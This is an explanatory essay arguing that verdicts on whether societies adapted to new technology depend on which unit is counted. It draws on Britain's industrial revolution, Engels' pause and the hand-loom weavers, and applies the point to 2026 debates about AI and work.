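# Nation, class or species: whose fate decides whether a society adapted to new technology

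## Why the verdict depends on who is counted

Technological adaptation is the process by which people rearrange their work, institutions and habits after a new technology has changed what is worth doing. Economists and historians have argued about its costs since the early nineteenth century, when machines transformed the British textile trades and prompted a debate known as the machinery question. In 1811 English textile workers known as Luddites began attacking the new frames. In 1821 David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles of Political Economy* and conceded that machines could harm wage workers. John Maynard Keynes wrote of "technological unemployment" in 1930. Advanced AI has reopened the dispute, and the most common reply to those worried about it is the old argument that societies have always adapted to new technology, so they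 will adapt to this one too.

Whether the reply is true of any past transition depends on the evidence and on the unit of judgement, meaning the person, group, nation or species whose fate decides whether a transition counts as successful adaptation. People usually choose this unit before they look at the evidence, and often don't state their choice. Two historians who choose different units can agree on every wage and every death in a period and still disagree about whether "society" adapted.

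### The argument from past adaptation

The usual argument starts with machines taking over tasks that people used to do, which economists call the displacement effect. Goods then become cheaper, people spend what they save on other things, and new tasks appear that humans do better than machines, which economists call the reinstatement effect. According to the argument, reinstatement exceeded displacement in each past technological revolution, so there is good reason to expect the same of AI. Han (2026) gives an academic version in *AI Civilization and the Transformation of Work*. Factories displaced farm labour but needed machine operators, engineers, managers and railway workers, and computers displaced typists and telephone operators but created work in software and data analysis. Han's evidence is a list of new kinds of work, which bears on how much work there was but gives little information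 about who got it.

Public figures made the same argument throughout 2026. In a speech titled *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026), a governor of the US central bank, acknowledged that new technologies create winners and losers in the short run, but said "history shows" broadly shared gains over a longer run. Barr added that how workers fare this time will depend on how "we, as a society, navigate this transition". A week later, Michael S. Derby of Reuters reported that Barr's colleague Christopher Waller had called AI a tool and said "We'll control it" and "That's what we always do." In November, the blogger who writes as Polemic Paine (2026) recalled the Luddites and Keynes in *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment* and concluded that "each time the human race went off and found something else to do".

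The subject of these sentences changes from speaker to speaker. Barr's is a society. Waller's "we" seems to mean Americans, but "always" includes transitions that no living American managed, so "we" has to refer to a group that outlasts its members. Polemic Paine's subject is the species. Francisco Jariego also called adaptation one of the fundamental advantages of the human species, in an essay for Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre that gathered expert views on AI and resilience. *Something Big Is Happening in AI*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, describes the nation as adapting. It says Americans are "adaptable, creative, and driven", and that this made their country the richest on earth. The headline of another Cato commentary, Schlott's *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026), ends "Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse"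 without specifying whose lives.

The speakers may still be right, because the species can adapt to a technology even when weavers do not. Listeners go wrong when they are worried about one group but accept an answer about another.

### The candidate units

The smallest unit is the person, followed from before the machine arrived until death. The next is the displaced occupation, a trade whose work a machine takes over, such as hand-loom weaving. Its incumbents, the people already in the trade when the machine arrives, can fare differently from the trade itself. An occupation may disappear while its former members prosper elsewhere, or it may survive for decades while their pay falls.

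A class is a group of people who stand in a similar relation to production, such as those who live by wages or those who own the mills. E. P. Thompson (1963), in *The Making of the English Working Class*, objected to treating class as a fixed thing. In his account, class "happens" when people come to feel that they share interests with one another and against somebody else, and most English working people came to feel this between 1780 and 1832, during industrialisation. On this view, a class can form during the transition being judged, in which case nobody could have named it beforehand as the group whose fate decides the verdict.

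The species includes everyone, but economists most often use the nation as their unit, partly because governments collect statistics by country and partly because a government can tax those who gain and help those who lose. A conquered people, however, lives under a state it does not control, and an accountant can add its losses to an imperial total or leave them out.

Each of these units can be judged by its living standards and by its standing, and one can improve while the other declines. Living standards are how well the unit's members live, including what they eat, how long they live, how hard they work and what their wages buy. Standing is how far the unit can shape its own future and command resources. A household on a generous allowance that the giver may stop at any time lives well but has little standing. A colony that wins independence during a slump gains standing while its people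 grow poorer. Waller conflated the two, since "We'll control it" is a claim about standing, while the accompanying prediction of better and more productive lives is mostly about living standards. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future distinguished them, describing resilience as the capacity to shape change as well as to endure it.

The distinction matters most for gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans will lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation in each. Living standards might hold steady or even rise during much of this process.

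### A worked example

A hypothetical nation has ten workers. Two are weavers who earn 20 each, and the other eight earn 10 each, so the nation's income is 120. When a weaving machine arrives, the weavers' earnings fall to 6 each, while cheap cloth and new trades raise the other eight to 15 each. National income rises to 132. Five people abroad earned 8 each spinning yarn by hand, and competition from the machines cuts their earnings to 4 each.

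Some years later the two weavers die. Two young people take their places in the workforce, enter the newer trades and earn 15 like everyone else. Nothing has changed for the spinners.

| Unit | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weaver | 20 | 6 | −70% |
| One of the other eight | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| The nation | 120 | 132 | +10% |
| The five spinners abroad | 40 | 20 | −50% |
| Nation and spinners together | 160 | 152 | −5% |
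| The nation, after the weavers' deaths | 120 | 150 | +25% |
| Nation and spinners, after the weavers' deaths | 160 | 170 | +6% |

All of these figures are correct, and an honest writer could base a verdict on any of them. The nation adapted, because its income rose by a tenth and eight people in ten gained. The weavers did not, because they lost 70 per cent and never recovered it. If these fifteen people are all of humanity, humanity grew poorer by a twentieth and later richer by a sixteenth, with two deaths in between. Polemic Paine's sentence about the human race holds at every stage because all fifteen always had something to do, and it would still hold if the machine had halved everybody's pay.

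These verdicts differ first in where they draw the boundary. The transition is a success from the start if only people within the nation count, but a failure for some years if the spinners abroad are included. The nation's government can help its own weavers but has no power to tax or pay people abroad. That is a decent reason to make it answerable for its citizens, but a poor reason to leave the spinners out of an account of what the machine did.

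The verdict also depends on which group within a nation is counted. Suppose that one of the eight owns the machine and takes the whole gain, so that his income goes from 10 to 50 while the other seven stay at 10. National income is again 132, up by the same 10 per cent, so the national figure alone does not distinguish this nation from the one in the table. But the total income of the nine who work for wages has fallen from 110 to 82, a loss of about a quarter. The passage in Ricardo that Han quotes is about this group. Ricardo wrote that replacing labour with machinery "is often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

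### The same persons or the same positions

The total rose from 132 to 150 although nobody got a raise, because two people earning 6 died and two people earning 15 replaced them. A comparison of persons follows the same individuals through time, and it shows that the weavers never recovered. A nation can still recover in a comparison of positions, which compares whoever holds a place now with whoever held it earlier.

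After the deaths, the nation looks very good. Everyone now earns 15, whereas the lowest-paid group earned 10 before the machine. No living person remembers a loss, because eight had a raise and the other two have never earned anything but 15. Even so, the verdict on these two newcomers depends on which earlier position they are compared with. They earn 50% more than the lowest-paid workers did before the machine, but 25% less than the weavers whose places they took.

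Polemic Paine's best example spans more than two centuries. About nine in ten working Americans farmed in 1790 and fewer than 2 per cent do now. A farmer of 1790 who had heard that figure would have expected mass idleness, because he could not have pictured his descendants working as dog groomers and phone repairers. The example is fair about how little the farmer could predict, but the new jobs went to people he never met, who were born into the new arrangement and did not have to adapt to it. Jariego made a related remark, that the future is always weird for people in the present but normal for those who will live in it.

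Over a century, we can only compare positions, because the people who first held them are dead. It would be wrong to ignore their descendants, who are just as real as the weavers and in most cases far better off. Over twenty or thirty years, we can also follow the same people, and the two methods give different answers. Barr, whose general view is hopeful, noticed this in one cohort, the people who enter work in the same years, and said that for them "the short run may have long-term consequences". Some studies find that employment has fallen among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, and research on earlier slumps has found that a bad start can depress earnings for a long time.

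### Whether gains may offset losses

Calling the nation's 10 per cent a success means weighing the gains of eight people against the losses of two. Under the strict standard that economists name after Vilfredo Pareto, a change is an improvement only if somebody gains and nobody loses. Hardly any new machine would meet it. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, two economists working in Britain, proposed a looser rule called the compensation test. Under this rule, a change is an improvement if the winners could pay the losers for their losses and still gain, whether or not they actually pay.

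In the example, the eight winners gain 5 each, or 40 in all, and the weavers lose 14 each, or 28 in all. If each winner handed over 3.5, the weavers would be back at 20 and the winners would keep 11.5, more than the 10 they started with, so the machine passes the test. It also passes in the variant where one owner takes everything, because his gain of 40 exceeds the losses of 28. Counting the spinners, who lose 20 between them, raises total losses to 48, and the machine fails. Because the result depends on where the boundary has already been drawn, the test cannot settle where it should go.

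The standard objection is that compensation is rarely paid. The weaver on 6 gets nothing from a payment that the winners could have made but didn't. Kaldor knew this and regarded payment as a political question on which economists had no special authority. Hicks argued that if a country applied the test to every change, almost everyone would in time be better off, because people who lose from one change gain from others. That is plausible for small losses scattered at random, but much less so for a man of fifty whose only skill has lost most of its market value. Even Barr, an optimist, described the history of serious efforts to help workers through such transitions as "not encouraging".

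The objection is stronger when the gains come long after the losses. *American Banker*, a trade newspaper, reported Waller's advice that policymakers should not stand in the way of the upheaval, because the eventual gains would outweigh "any short-run costs". His argument resembles the compensation test, but with winners and losers in different decades. In the example, national income rises by a further 18 only after the weavers have died, when it is too late to pay them. A government could borrow against the later gains to pay the weavers while they are alive, but it would have to decide to do so while the gains were still a forecast.

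Compensation in money also does not restore a person's social standing. A weaver whose income the others have restored to 20 receives 14 of that, or 70 per cent, as a grant. He eats as well as he did before, but he used to have a skill that other people needed, and now he depends on them continuing to vote for the payment.

### Who is left to tell the story

Survivorship bias is another reason why the larger and longer-lived units tend to come out well. It is the error of judging only from those who lasted because those who did not are missing from the record. An investor commits it by averaging the returns of the funds that still trade and forgetting the ones that closed. In the worked example, a researcher who interviewed the whole nation after the weavers' deaths would get truthful answers from ten people, none of whom had lost out because of the machine.

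Historians have their own form of the problem, which the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield named after the Whigs, the English party that saw itself as the champion of liberty against the crown. *The Whig Interpretation of History* (Butterfield, 1931) described a habit of praising revolutions so long as they succeed and of telling a story that becomes "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". *Whig History at Eighty*, in the magazine *First Things*, more bluntly described such history as "written by and for the winners".

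Butterfield traced Whig history to abridgment. No one can tell the whole past, so a general historian must leave things out, and the Whig historian leaves out whatever has no direct bearing on the present. He divides people of the past into those who furthered progress and those who stood in its way, then draws a line from the first group to the present day and comes to mistake it for a line of causes. The result also depends heavily on which question the historian asks. Butterfield contrasted asking to whom we owe our religious liberty with asking why people in the sixteenth century were so given to persecution. He was writing about Protestants and Catholics, not machines, but the contrast applies easily to technology. Asking "What happened to the people who were weaving when the power loom came?" avoids the assumption of survival built into "How did we adapt to the power loom?"

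Thompson wrote partly to raise that second question. He complained that in histories that search the period for forerunners of the welfare state or of modern industrial relations, only the successful are remembered and "the losers themselves are forgotten". He granted that the weavers' and Luddites' hostility to the new industry may have been backward-looking and their plots foolhardy. But he argued that they had to live through the change and later generations did not, and that if they were casualties in their own lives, nothing that came afterwards altered that. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future made a similar observation about AI in January 2026, writing that how people define resilience "will determine which losses remain visible".

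The bias is stronger for some units than for others. Ruined trades and conquered peoples have often left descendants, petitions and court records, so a patient historian can count the failures alongside the successes. No such count is possible for the species, because only survivors can look back on its record. They would find that humanity had survived every transition so far whether the odds had been good or poor.

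## Britain, 1760 to 1870: one nation and its classes

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and it is the usual example behind the claim that societies adapt. Judged as one nation, it did adapt. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, estimate that income per head grew by 0.48 per cent a year between 1700 and 1870. This was more than double the English rate of 0.20 per cent over the previous four centuries, and it multiplied average income by about two and a quarter. Taking a longer view, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2021) argues that the industrial revolution began a world in which the median person lives in far better material conditions than the richest people of earlier times.

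The nation's population also grew faster, with the growth rate rising from about 0.36 per cent a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13 per cent over the next fifty years. In earlier centuries, growth that fast would have pushed wages down, because more people had to live off much the same land. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, estimated that under those conditions real wages would have fallen by about a quarter by 1820. Instead, they rose by 12 per cent. They then rose faster, and by 1860 they were 55 per cent above their 1770 level, while output per worker was 64 per cent above its 1770 level. According to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), the number of Britons in work also grew, from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and unemployment generally stayed modest.

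### Engels' pause

The result looks worse when the nation is divided by class. Dillow (2026), in *Marx on AI*, objects to any statement about what "we" do with technology because owners and workers have different interests and owners make most of the decisions. Friedrich Engels, a German manufacturer's son who knew Manchester well, made a similar complaint in 1845, when he wrote that England's industrialists grew rich on the misery of wage earners.

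In *Engels' pause* (2009), Robert Allen, an economic historian at Oxford, tested this against modern statistics, comparing output per worker with Charles Feinstein's index of manual workers' real wages. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster, rising by 123 per cent while output per worker rose by 90 per cent. Wages did worst from 1800 to 1830, when they did not grow at all while output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year. Allen called the decades in which wages lagged behind output "Engels' pause".

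The often-quoted rises of 46 per cent in output per worker and 12 per cent in real wages need correcting. Crafts, whose earlier work on national income Allen had used, recalculated the 46 per cent by the same method and got 39. The 12 per cent comes from Feinstein's original index, and the version with Allen's own cost-of-living figures gives 18. Crafts also produced a series from newer national accounts, which implies that output per worker rose 38 per cent and real wages 21 per cent between 1780 and 1840. Wages still lagged, but the gap was half as wide as the one usually quoted. *Artificial Intelligence and the Engels' Pause* (2026), an article on the Northern Irish politics site Slugger O'Toole, repeated the old figures as recently as November.

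### Why wages stalled and then caught up

Allen explained the pause with a model of the whole economy. In this model, new technology lets each worker do the work of more than one, as if the workforce had grown without any more buildings or tools. Capital becomes scarce and its return rises. How much this hurts wages depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers swap capital for labour when their relative prices change. Allen put it at about 0.2 for 1810. If labour became 10 per cent more expensive relative to capital, employers would raise the amount of capital per worker by only about 2 per cent. Most trades still used the old tools, and every new job in a town required a roughly fixed amount of housing and street. Because employers could do so little to economise on capital, its owners earned more. Allen's estimates show the gross profit rate doubling,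 from near 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to about half.

The high profits eventually ended the scarcity that had caused them. Surviving household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so the money for investment came from people with property. Allen estimated that they invested 19.6 per cent of profits and 13.8 per cent of rents:

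investment = 0.196 × profits + 0.138 × rents

Any shift of income towards capitalists therefore raised investment. With Allen's income shares, the formula gives investment of 7.5 per cent of national income in 1780 and 9.3 per cent in 1840. By the middle of the century capital was growing as fast as the effective workforce, and higher productivity began to raise wages. Allen gave the model income shares for only 1770 and 1860, yet wages in the model began to rise at about the right date. This is decent evidence for the model, though other causes could have produced the same timing.

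When Allen reran the model without population growth, the pause almost disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip so many new workers. But after 1860 the population kept growing as fast as before, and wages rose anyway. Allen treats other plausible causes, such as cheap American grain and emigration, as helpful but secondary.

On this account, low wages helped pay for the higher wages that came later. If so, the workers of 1800 gave up income without being asked, and the benefit went largely to their grandchildren.

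Other economists put more weight on the kind of work that machines created. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) accepts Allen's pattern and adds that new tasks became more plentiful in the later nineteenth century and drove wages up. Caixin's *恩格斯停顿会重演吗？* ("Will the Engels pause recur?", 2026), an essay by Li Jia and Zhang Dandan, points out that the eventual rise in wages in Allen's account depends on machines needing people to operate them, so that more capital eventually makes labour more valuable. AI can also replace those people, in which case accumulating more of it need not raise wages.

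### Whether owners gained at workers' expense

Crafts accepted Allen's series for money wages and the cost of living but combined them with the national accounts from Broadberry and colleagues' 2015 book. The resulting shares of national income look very different from Allen's.

| Year | Labour, Allen | Labour, Crafts | Profits, Allen | Profits, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
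| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 1820 | 48.3% | 59.0% | 35.9% | 25.2% |
| 1840 | 49.0% | 59.2% | 38.5% | 28.3% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% | 47.1% | 31.3% |

The disagreement is about prices. Labour's share is the wage bill divided by the value of output, or wL/pY, where w is the money wage, L the number of workers, Y the quantity of output and p its price. Allen had no good annual series for p and worked from wages adjusted for the cost of living. But workers bought bread and paid rent, while many of their employers sold cotton cloth, which kept getting cheaper. Between 1780 and 1840 the average wage rose by 21 per cent when adjusted for the cost of living, but by 44 per cent, slightly faster than output per worker, when adjusted for the price of what the country produced.

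Profits grew, but on Crafts's figures they grew at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 21.8 per cent in 1770 to 8.5 per cent in 1860. Crafts called this a redistribution between "vieux riche and nouveau riche". Allen's later research is consistent with this. Using social tables (contemporary lists of families by rank and income), he estimated labour's share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846.

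This is a problem for Allen's explanation as well as his numbers. With Crafts's shares, the savings formula has investment barely rising, from 7.2 per cent of national income in 1780 to 7.3 per cent in 1840. The check is rough, because Allen estimated the formula from his own shares. Still, his mechanism seems to need a transfer of income from labour that the newer accounts do not show.

Cheaper cloth did little for mill hands' families, who spent most of their wages on food. Some of the benefit also went to customers abroad. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by over two-fifths between 1801 and 1840, so the country had to ship far more cloth for the same quantity of foreign goods. Crafts is probably right that employers did not take an ever larger share of what workers produced, but Allen is right that workers' lives improved more slowly than their output grew.

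### The standard-of-living debate

Historians have argued for generations whether industrialisation made British workers better or worse off. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson found that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, and thought this would settle most of the debate. Feinstein then found that real wages rose by 12 per cent between 1780 and 1840, the figure Allen used. Gregory Clark, a more optimistic economic historian, put the rise over the same period at 46.5 per cent.

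Feinstein and Clark largely agree about what employers paid but disagree about how much those wages could buy, mostly after 1815. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), trace much of the gap to bread. Clark estimated its price from the price of wheat because he suspected that bakers had been selling worse loaves, while Allen used recorded prices of a standard loaf whose quality the law defined. Clark's earlier index also gave bread a small share of the family budget, based partly on a political pamphlet of 1734, though he later raised that share. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's index for good reasons, but other recent researchers have used Clark's. Between 1815 and 1851, real wages rose by 51 per cent on Clark's figures and 25 per cent on Allen's.

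Part of the disagreement over living standards is about whether to measure a day's wage, a year's income or a family's standard of living. Day wages are the easiest to find, but a household lives on what it earns in a year. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal Wages?*, used the pay of men on annual contracts and concluded that older series underestimate incomes in the industrial revolution because they assume too short a working year. Their figures show incomes rising by 35 per cent between 1780 and 1840, though some of that rise came from working more days. Feinstein allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of town life, and found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s, according to the summary that Equitable Growth, a Washington research centre, reproduces. National averages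 also hide regional differences, such as the rise in farm wages in the north, near the new industries, relative to the south.

Health fared worse than wages, at least in the towns. Bradford's population grew from 29,000 to 77,000 between 1801 and 1831, and sewers and clean water did not keep pace. Acemoglu and Johnson cite parts of Manchester where 7,095 people shared 33 privies. Urban death rates rose from the 1820s, and Mokyr thinks conditions in the cities may have kept worsening until at least the 1850s. A labourer who moved to Manchester for higher pay could appear better off in every wage series even if more of his children died.

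Historians have also used the heights of soldiers and convicts, since hunger and disease in childhood stunt growth. In several of these series, men born between 1825 and 1850 were shorter than men born somewhat earlier. But army recruits were volunteers, which weakens the evidence. If better civilian jobs drew taller men away from the army, the average height of recruits would fall even if the average height of the population stayed the same.

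E. P. Thompson made the more basic objection that some of the bitterest conflicts of the period were about matters "not encompassed by cost-of-living series", among them working hours, child labour, security and independence. A man who left his own workshop for a mill might earn more, but he now worked to the factory's clock and under its overseers. Thompson described this as a fall in status, from directing his own work to being a servant or a "hand". He was complaining that economists had measured living standards but not standing, a gap that a better price index would not have filled.

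A weakness in his case is that a community's losses are hard to weigh against anything else. Some people were glad to leave the village. The number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, so a fair number of people became clerks, shopkeepers and the like, and a history of the working class leaves them out because they had risen out of it.

### The argument in 2026

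Fear of AI has brought these series back into the news. Fortune (2026) wrote in February that the pause "may be happening again". In May, *The Economist* replied that the pause was a poor guide to AI. Wages had grown no more slowly during it than in the half-century before, the mix of occupations had changed little until the 1850s, and all the country's steam engines in 1830 had about as much power as a thousand modern cars. War and tariffs on imported grain had made food expensive, it argued, so the blame lay with "politicians, not machines". ITIF, a think tank that favours rapid innovation, added that productivity grew too slowly for anyone to gain much.

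In June, Sarah O'Connor described the dispute, which she found perplexing, in her Financial Times column *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* The data are patchy, and Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state, so there is little reason to expect its wages to predict ours. O'Connor recommended looking at particular groups instead, and cited Benjamin Schneider's recent research on hand spinners, most of them women, who lost their trade to machines.

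The optimists of 2026 have contributed mainly a better reading of existing evidence. *The Economist*'s case relies on figures Crafts published in 2020. It succeeds against the claim that steam engines made British workers poorer while mill owners took the gains. It does less to show that the nation adapted well, because a judgment of the whole nation has to include what its politicians did, and they kept tariffs on grain. The landowners who dominated Parliament used the tariffs to protect their rents, while wage earners, who had almost no votes, paid more for bread.

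### How many working lives fitted inside the pause

Many children started work at about ten. If they worked for forty years, until the age of fifty, the sixty years from 1780 to 1840 covered one and a half working lives, and everyone who started work between 1780 and 1800 spent a whole career inside the pause. The Slugger O'Toole article counts two generations, allowing thirty years for each. Mokyr and his co-authors, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, wrote that by many estimates it took "longer than an average working lifetime" for wages to reflect the new productivity.

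Crafts's figures show what each cohort could have noticed. The table compares the national average in the year a cohort started work with the average forty years later.

| Started work | Stopped work | Rise in real wages | Rise in output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 1810 | 10% | 19% |
| 1780 | 1820 | 6% | 11% |
| 1790 | 1830 | 5% | 20% |
| 1800 | 1840 | 16% | 26% |
| 1810 | 1850 | 36% | 30% |
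| 1820 | 1860 | 39% | 42% |

Over a forty-year working life, someone who started in 1790 saw average wages rise by about a tenth of one per cent a year, while someone who started in 1820 saw a gain eight times as large. Using Clark's prices would date the gains earlier, but people who started work in 1775 would still have gained little over their forty years, because real wages were stagnant before 1815 in all the main series.

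These are averages for all workers, and some did far worse. Hand-loom weavers' earnings collapsed. Even in the cotton factories, the most modern workplaces in the world, real wages rose little between about 1820 and 1850.

### Unions, the vote and factory law

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that higher productivity does not raise wages by itself. Wages depend on what one more worker would add to output, and a machine that takes over a task can lower that amount even as it raises output per head. They think workers share in the gains only when technology creates new tasks for people and workers have enough power to claim a share. Early industrial Britain had little of either. New tasks were scarce until the railways of the 1830s and not widespread until after about 1850. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. The law stopped workers from bargaining together, while factory owners in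 some districts agreed not to hire anyone who had left another mill.

The dates fit the argument about tasks better than the argument about power. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves report wide agreement that real wages grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s. The vote cannot have started this rise, because the Reform Act of 1832 enfranchised much of the middle class but very few workers, and most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867. Unions had no secure legal status until 1871. Allen's model includes neither unions nor voters, yet it still produces a rise in wages at the right time.

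*The Economist* goes further and suggests that prosperity came first. It says the Chartists, who campaigned for votes for working men, gained ground only once wages were rising in the 1840s. This seems doubtful, because the Chartist petition of 1842, which Parliament rejected, gathered over three million signatures during a severe slump.

Power is a more plausible explanation for what happened after 1860 than for what came before. Between 1860 and 1900 real wages grew by 1.61 per cent a year and output per worker by 1.03 per cent, so workers were recovering ground they had lost earlier. Unions and the electorate both expanded in those decades, but imports of cheap American grain also grew, and millions of people emigrated, which left fewer competing for work at home. Allen's model tracks income shares less closely in this period than before 1860, which he attributes to the opening of the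 economy to trade and migration. Stronger unions are another possible reason, and national averages cannot separate the two.

Hours and safety depended more directly on politics. Acts of 1833 and 1847 limited the working day in textile mills, first for children and then for women too. Rising productivity had not forced mill owners to do this on their own. Workers had campaigned hard for these laws, but they had to persuade a Parliament they did not elect, so their living standards improved at the discretion of others. Their political standing improved more slowly, and even after the reform of 1867, most British men and all British women had no vote in general elections.

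## Hand-loom weavers and hand spinners: the displaced occupation

The hand-loom weavers of Lancashire, whose earnings collapsed during Engels' pause, are the most familiar example of a displaced occupation. Their trade was younger than people tend to imagine. Spinning machines made it possible, and other machines destroyed it within three generations. According to Duncan Bythell's *The Handloom Weavers* (1969), cotton hand weavers did not exist as a body before the 1770s and had effectively vanished by the late 1840s. Before the 1770s, English spinners could rarely make cotton yarn strong enough for the warp, the lengthwise threads that a loom holds taut, so weavers combined cotton with a linen warp. Richard Arkwright's water frame, an early spinning machine, produced cotton yarn that was strong enough, and in 1774 he obtained an Act of Parliament that lifted a ban on all-cotton cloth.

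### Cheap yarn and the golden age

Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, traces the rise and collapse of hand-loom weaving. In the 1780s spinning mills began to produce large quantities of cheap yarn, which only hand weavers could make into cloth. Manufacturers competed for weavers, and many workers entered the trade. The number of hand-loom weavers in Britain peaked at close to a quarter of a million around 1810 to 1820. In 1768 a weaver in Manchester had earned about as much as a building labourer. From the late 1790s weavers earned more than labourers, and they kept that lead for about twenty years, apart from a brief dip after war resumed in 1803.

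Reports of weavers' earnings from the time vary with the skill and effort of the worker, so Allen also worked them out from prices. A manufacturer supplied yarn to the weaver's cottage, collected the finished cloth and paid by the piece. The weaver therefore received whatever was left of the cloth's price after the other costs:

weekly income = (price of a piece − cost of its yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces woven per week

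The number of pieces a weaver made depended on how many times a minute the shuttle crossed the loom. A good weaver made 100 of these crossings, called picks, a minute while the loom was running, but he spent about 35 per cent of his time setting up and mending broken threads, so he averaged 65. Allen assumed nine and a half hours of actual work a day and five days a week, since weavers commonly took Monday off as well as Sunday. On these assumptions, a man wove just over two 29-yard pieces of a standard printing cloth a week.

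Between 1800 and 1814 such a piece sold for 279 pence on average and contained about 189 pence worth of yarn, which left 90 pence for the manufacturer and the weaver to divide. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned only a labourer's wage, the price would have been 249 pence. Weavers therefore earned an extra 30 pence per piece because they were scarce, or a little over five shillings a week. This premium was precarious, because a fall of a tenth in the price of cloth, with other costs unchanged, would have removed almost all of it.

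Contemporaries disagreed about how well weavers had lived in the golden age. William Radcliffe, whose father took up the loom after the family lost its estates, remembered that an industrious young weaver could save enough in a few years to set up as a manufacturer, though few tried. He dated the best years from 1788 to 1803. Tilly (1994), in *Connections*, contrasts his account with the diary of William Rowbottom, an Oldham weaver who wrote of "most torturing misery" in 1793. Allen's figures partly reconcile the two. They show that weavers' earnings in the early 1790s were still close to a labourer's, so Radcliffe seems to have dated the start of the golden age several years too early.

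### How a slower loom could compete

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, took up the idea of a power loom after a conversation on holiday in 1784. He spent about £30,000 on it and never built a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1803, but it was much slower than a good hand-loom weaver.

| Loom | Date | Effective picks per minute |
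|---|---|---|
| Hand loom, good weaver | about 1800 | 65 |
| Horrocks's power loom | 1803 | 35 |
| Improved versions of it | about 1820 | 65 |
| Roberts's power loom | 1822 | 76 |
| Best power looms | 1836 | 100 |
| Kenworthy and Bullough's power loom | 1842 | 130 |
| Best power looms | 1860 | 200 |

Mill owners made up for the low speed partly by running the looms for twelve to fourteen hours a day. They also hired women, at lower wages than a hand weaver earned. The dressing machine, which Thomas Johnson of Stockport patented in the same year, mattered even more. It coated the warp with flour paste before it went onto the loom, so the weaver no longer had to stop to do this. One woman with an assistant could then mind two looms. In a twelve-hour day, two looms at 35 picks a minute made about 50,000 picks, while a good man at a hand loom made about 37,000.

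Allen then asked how fast a power loom had to be before anyone would invest in it. He took a mill of 100 looms, which cost about £4,500 to build and equip, and solved this equation for the rate of return, r:

K = Σ (pq − costs) / (1 + r)^t, summed over years t = 1 to 10

Here K is the cost of the mill, p the price of a piece and q the number of pieces it made in a year. Investors expected a return of 10 to 15 per cent. At the prices of 1800 to 1814, a mill with dressing machines returned 10 per cent if its looms ran at 36 picks a minute and 15 per cent at 38, very close to the speed of Horrocks's loom when it came into use. Allen then repeated the calculation with cloth at 249 pence, as if weavers had earned labourers' wages. The loom now had to reach 64 picks a minute, which took manufacturers until about 1820. On this account, the weavers' high earnings led to their replacement by making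 a poor machine worth buying, which its users could then improve while it paid for itself.

Allen even says that without the golden age the power loom might never have appeared. The dates don't quite support this. Cartwright began work on a power loom in the 1780s and Horrocks in 1795, both before earnings surged, so high pay explains why the loom was profitable in 1803 better than why people were trying to build one. Allen's other evidence comes from Ulster, where linen weavers still worked by hand in the 1840s, although the power loom needed only minor changes to weave linen. A hand weaver there cost about a shilling a day. After the Famine, deaths and emigration raised wages, and manufacturers brought in power looms. This is good evidence that wages affect when employers adopt a machine, but it doesn't show that wages lead people to invent one, because the power loom already existed.

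### The fall in earnings

By the middle of the nineteenth century, building labourers in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as hand weavers. Historians agree that weavers' wages collapsed but disagree about when. Allen dates the collapse mainly to the 1820s, with employment falling soon afterwards, whereas Acemoglu and Johnson report that real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

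The date of the fall affects how much of it can be blamed on the power loom. Few firms had installed power looms before 1820, so if Acemoglu and Johnson are right, something else caused much of the early fall. The most likely explanation is overcrowding. Women who had lost their spinning work, migrants from Ireland, and weavers of wool and linen had all moved into cotton weaving while it paid well, and they were still there when demand weakened. Faster power looms then spread in the 1820s and pushed down the price of cloth, and the hand weaver's share fell with it.

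At the start of the nineteenth century, a weaver could earn up to 23 shillings a week, according to the Open University's *Alas Poor Weavers*. By 1826, during a trade depression, weavers were working long hours for very little pay. That April, crowds in east Lancashire broke into mills and smashed power looms.

These figures compare wages in the trade at different times and don't follow individual weavers, so they can't show what happened to those who left. If the most able weavers found other work first, the figures exaggerate the losses of those who had entered in the good years. That effect would have to be very large to explain a fall of this size.

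### Why weavers stayed

A man who took up weaving at twenty in 1800 was forty when the power loom began to spread. Weaving mills had little work for him, even though they were the obvious place to go. Allen took his cost figures from John Lyons's doctoral thesis, which reconstructed the staff and equipment of a model mill year by year. With dressing machines, the model mill needed only about fifty weavers for its 100 looms. Most production workers in such mills were women, and a mill weaver earned about 11 shillings a week in 1818. The mill also had twelve overhead staff, including an engineer and three mechanics, whose skills a hand weaver did not have.

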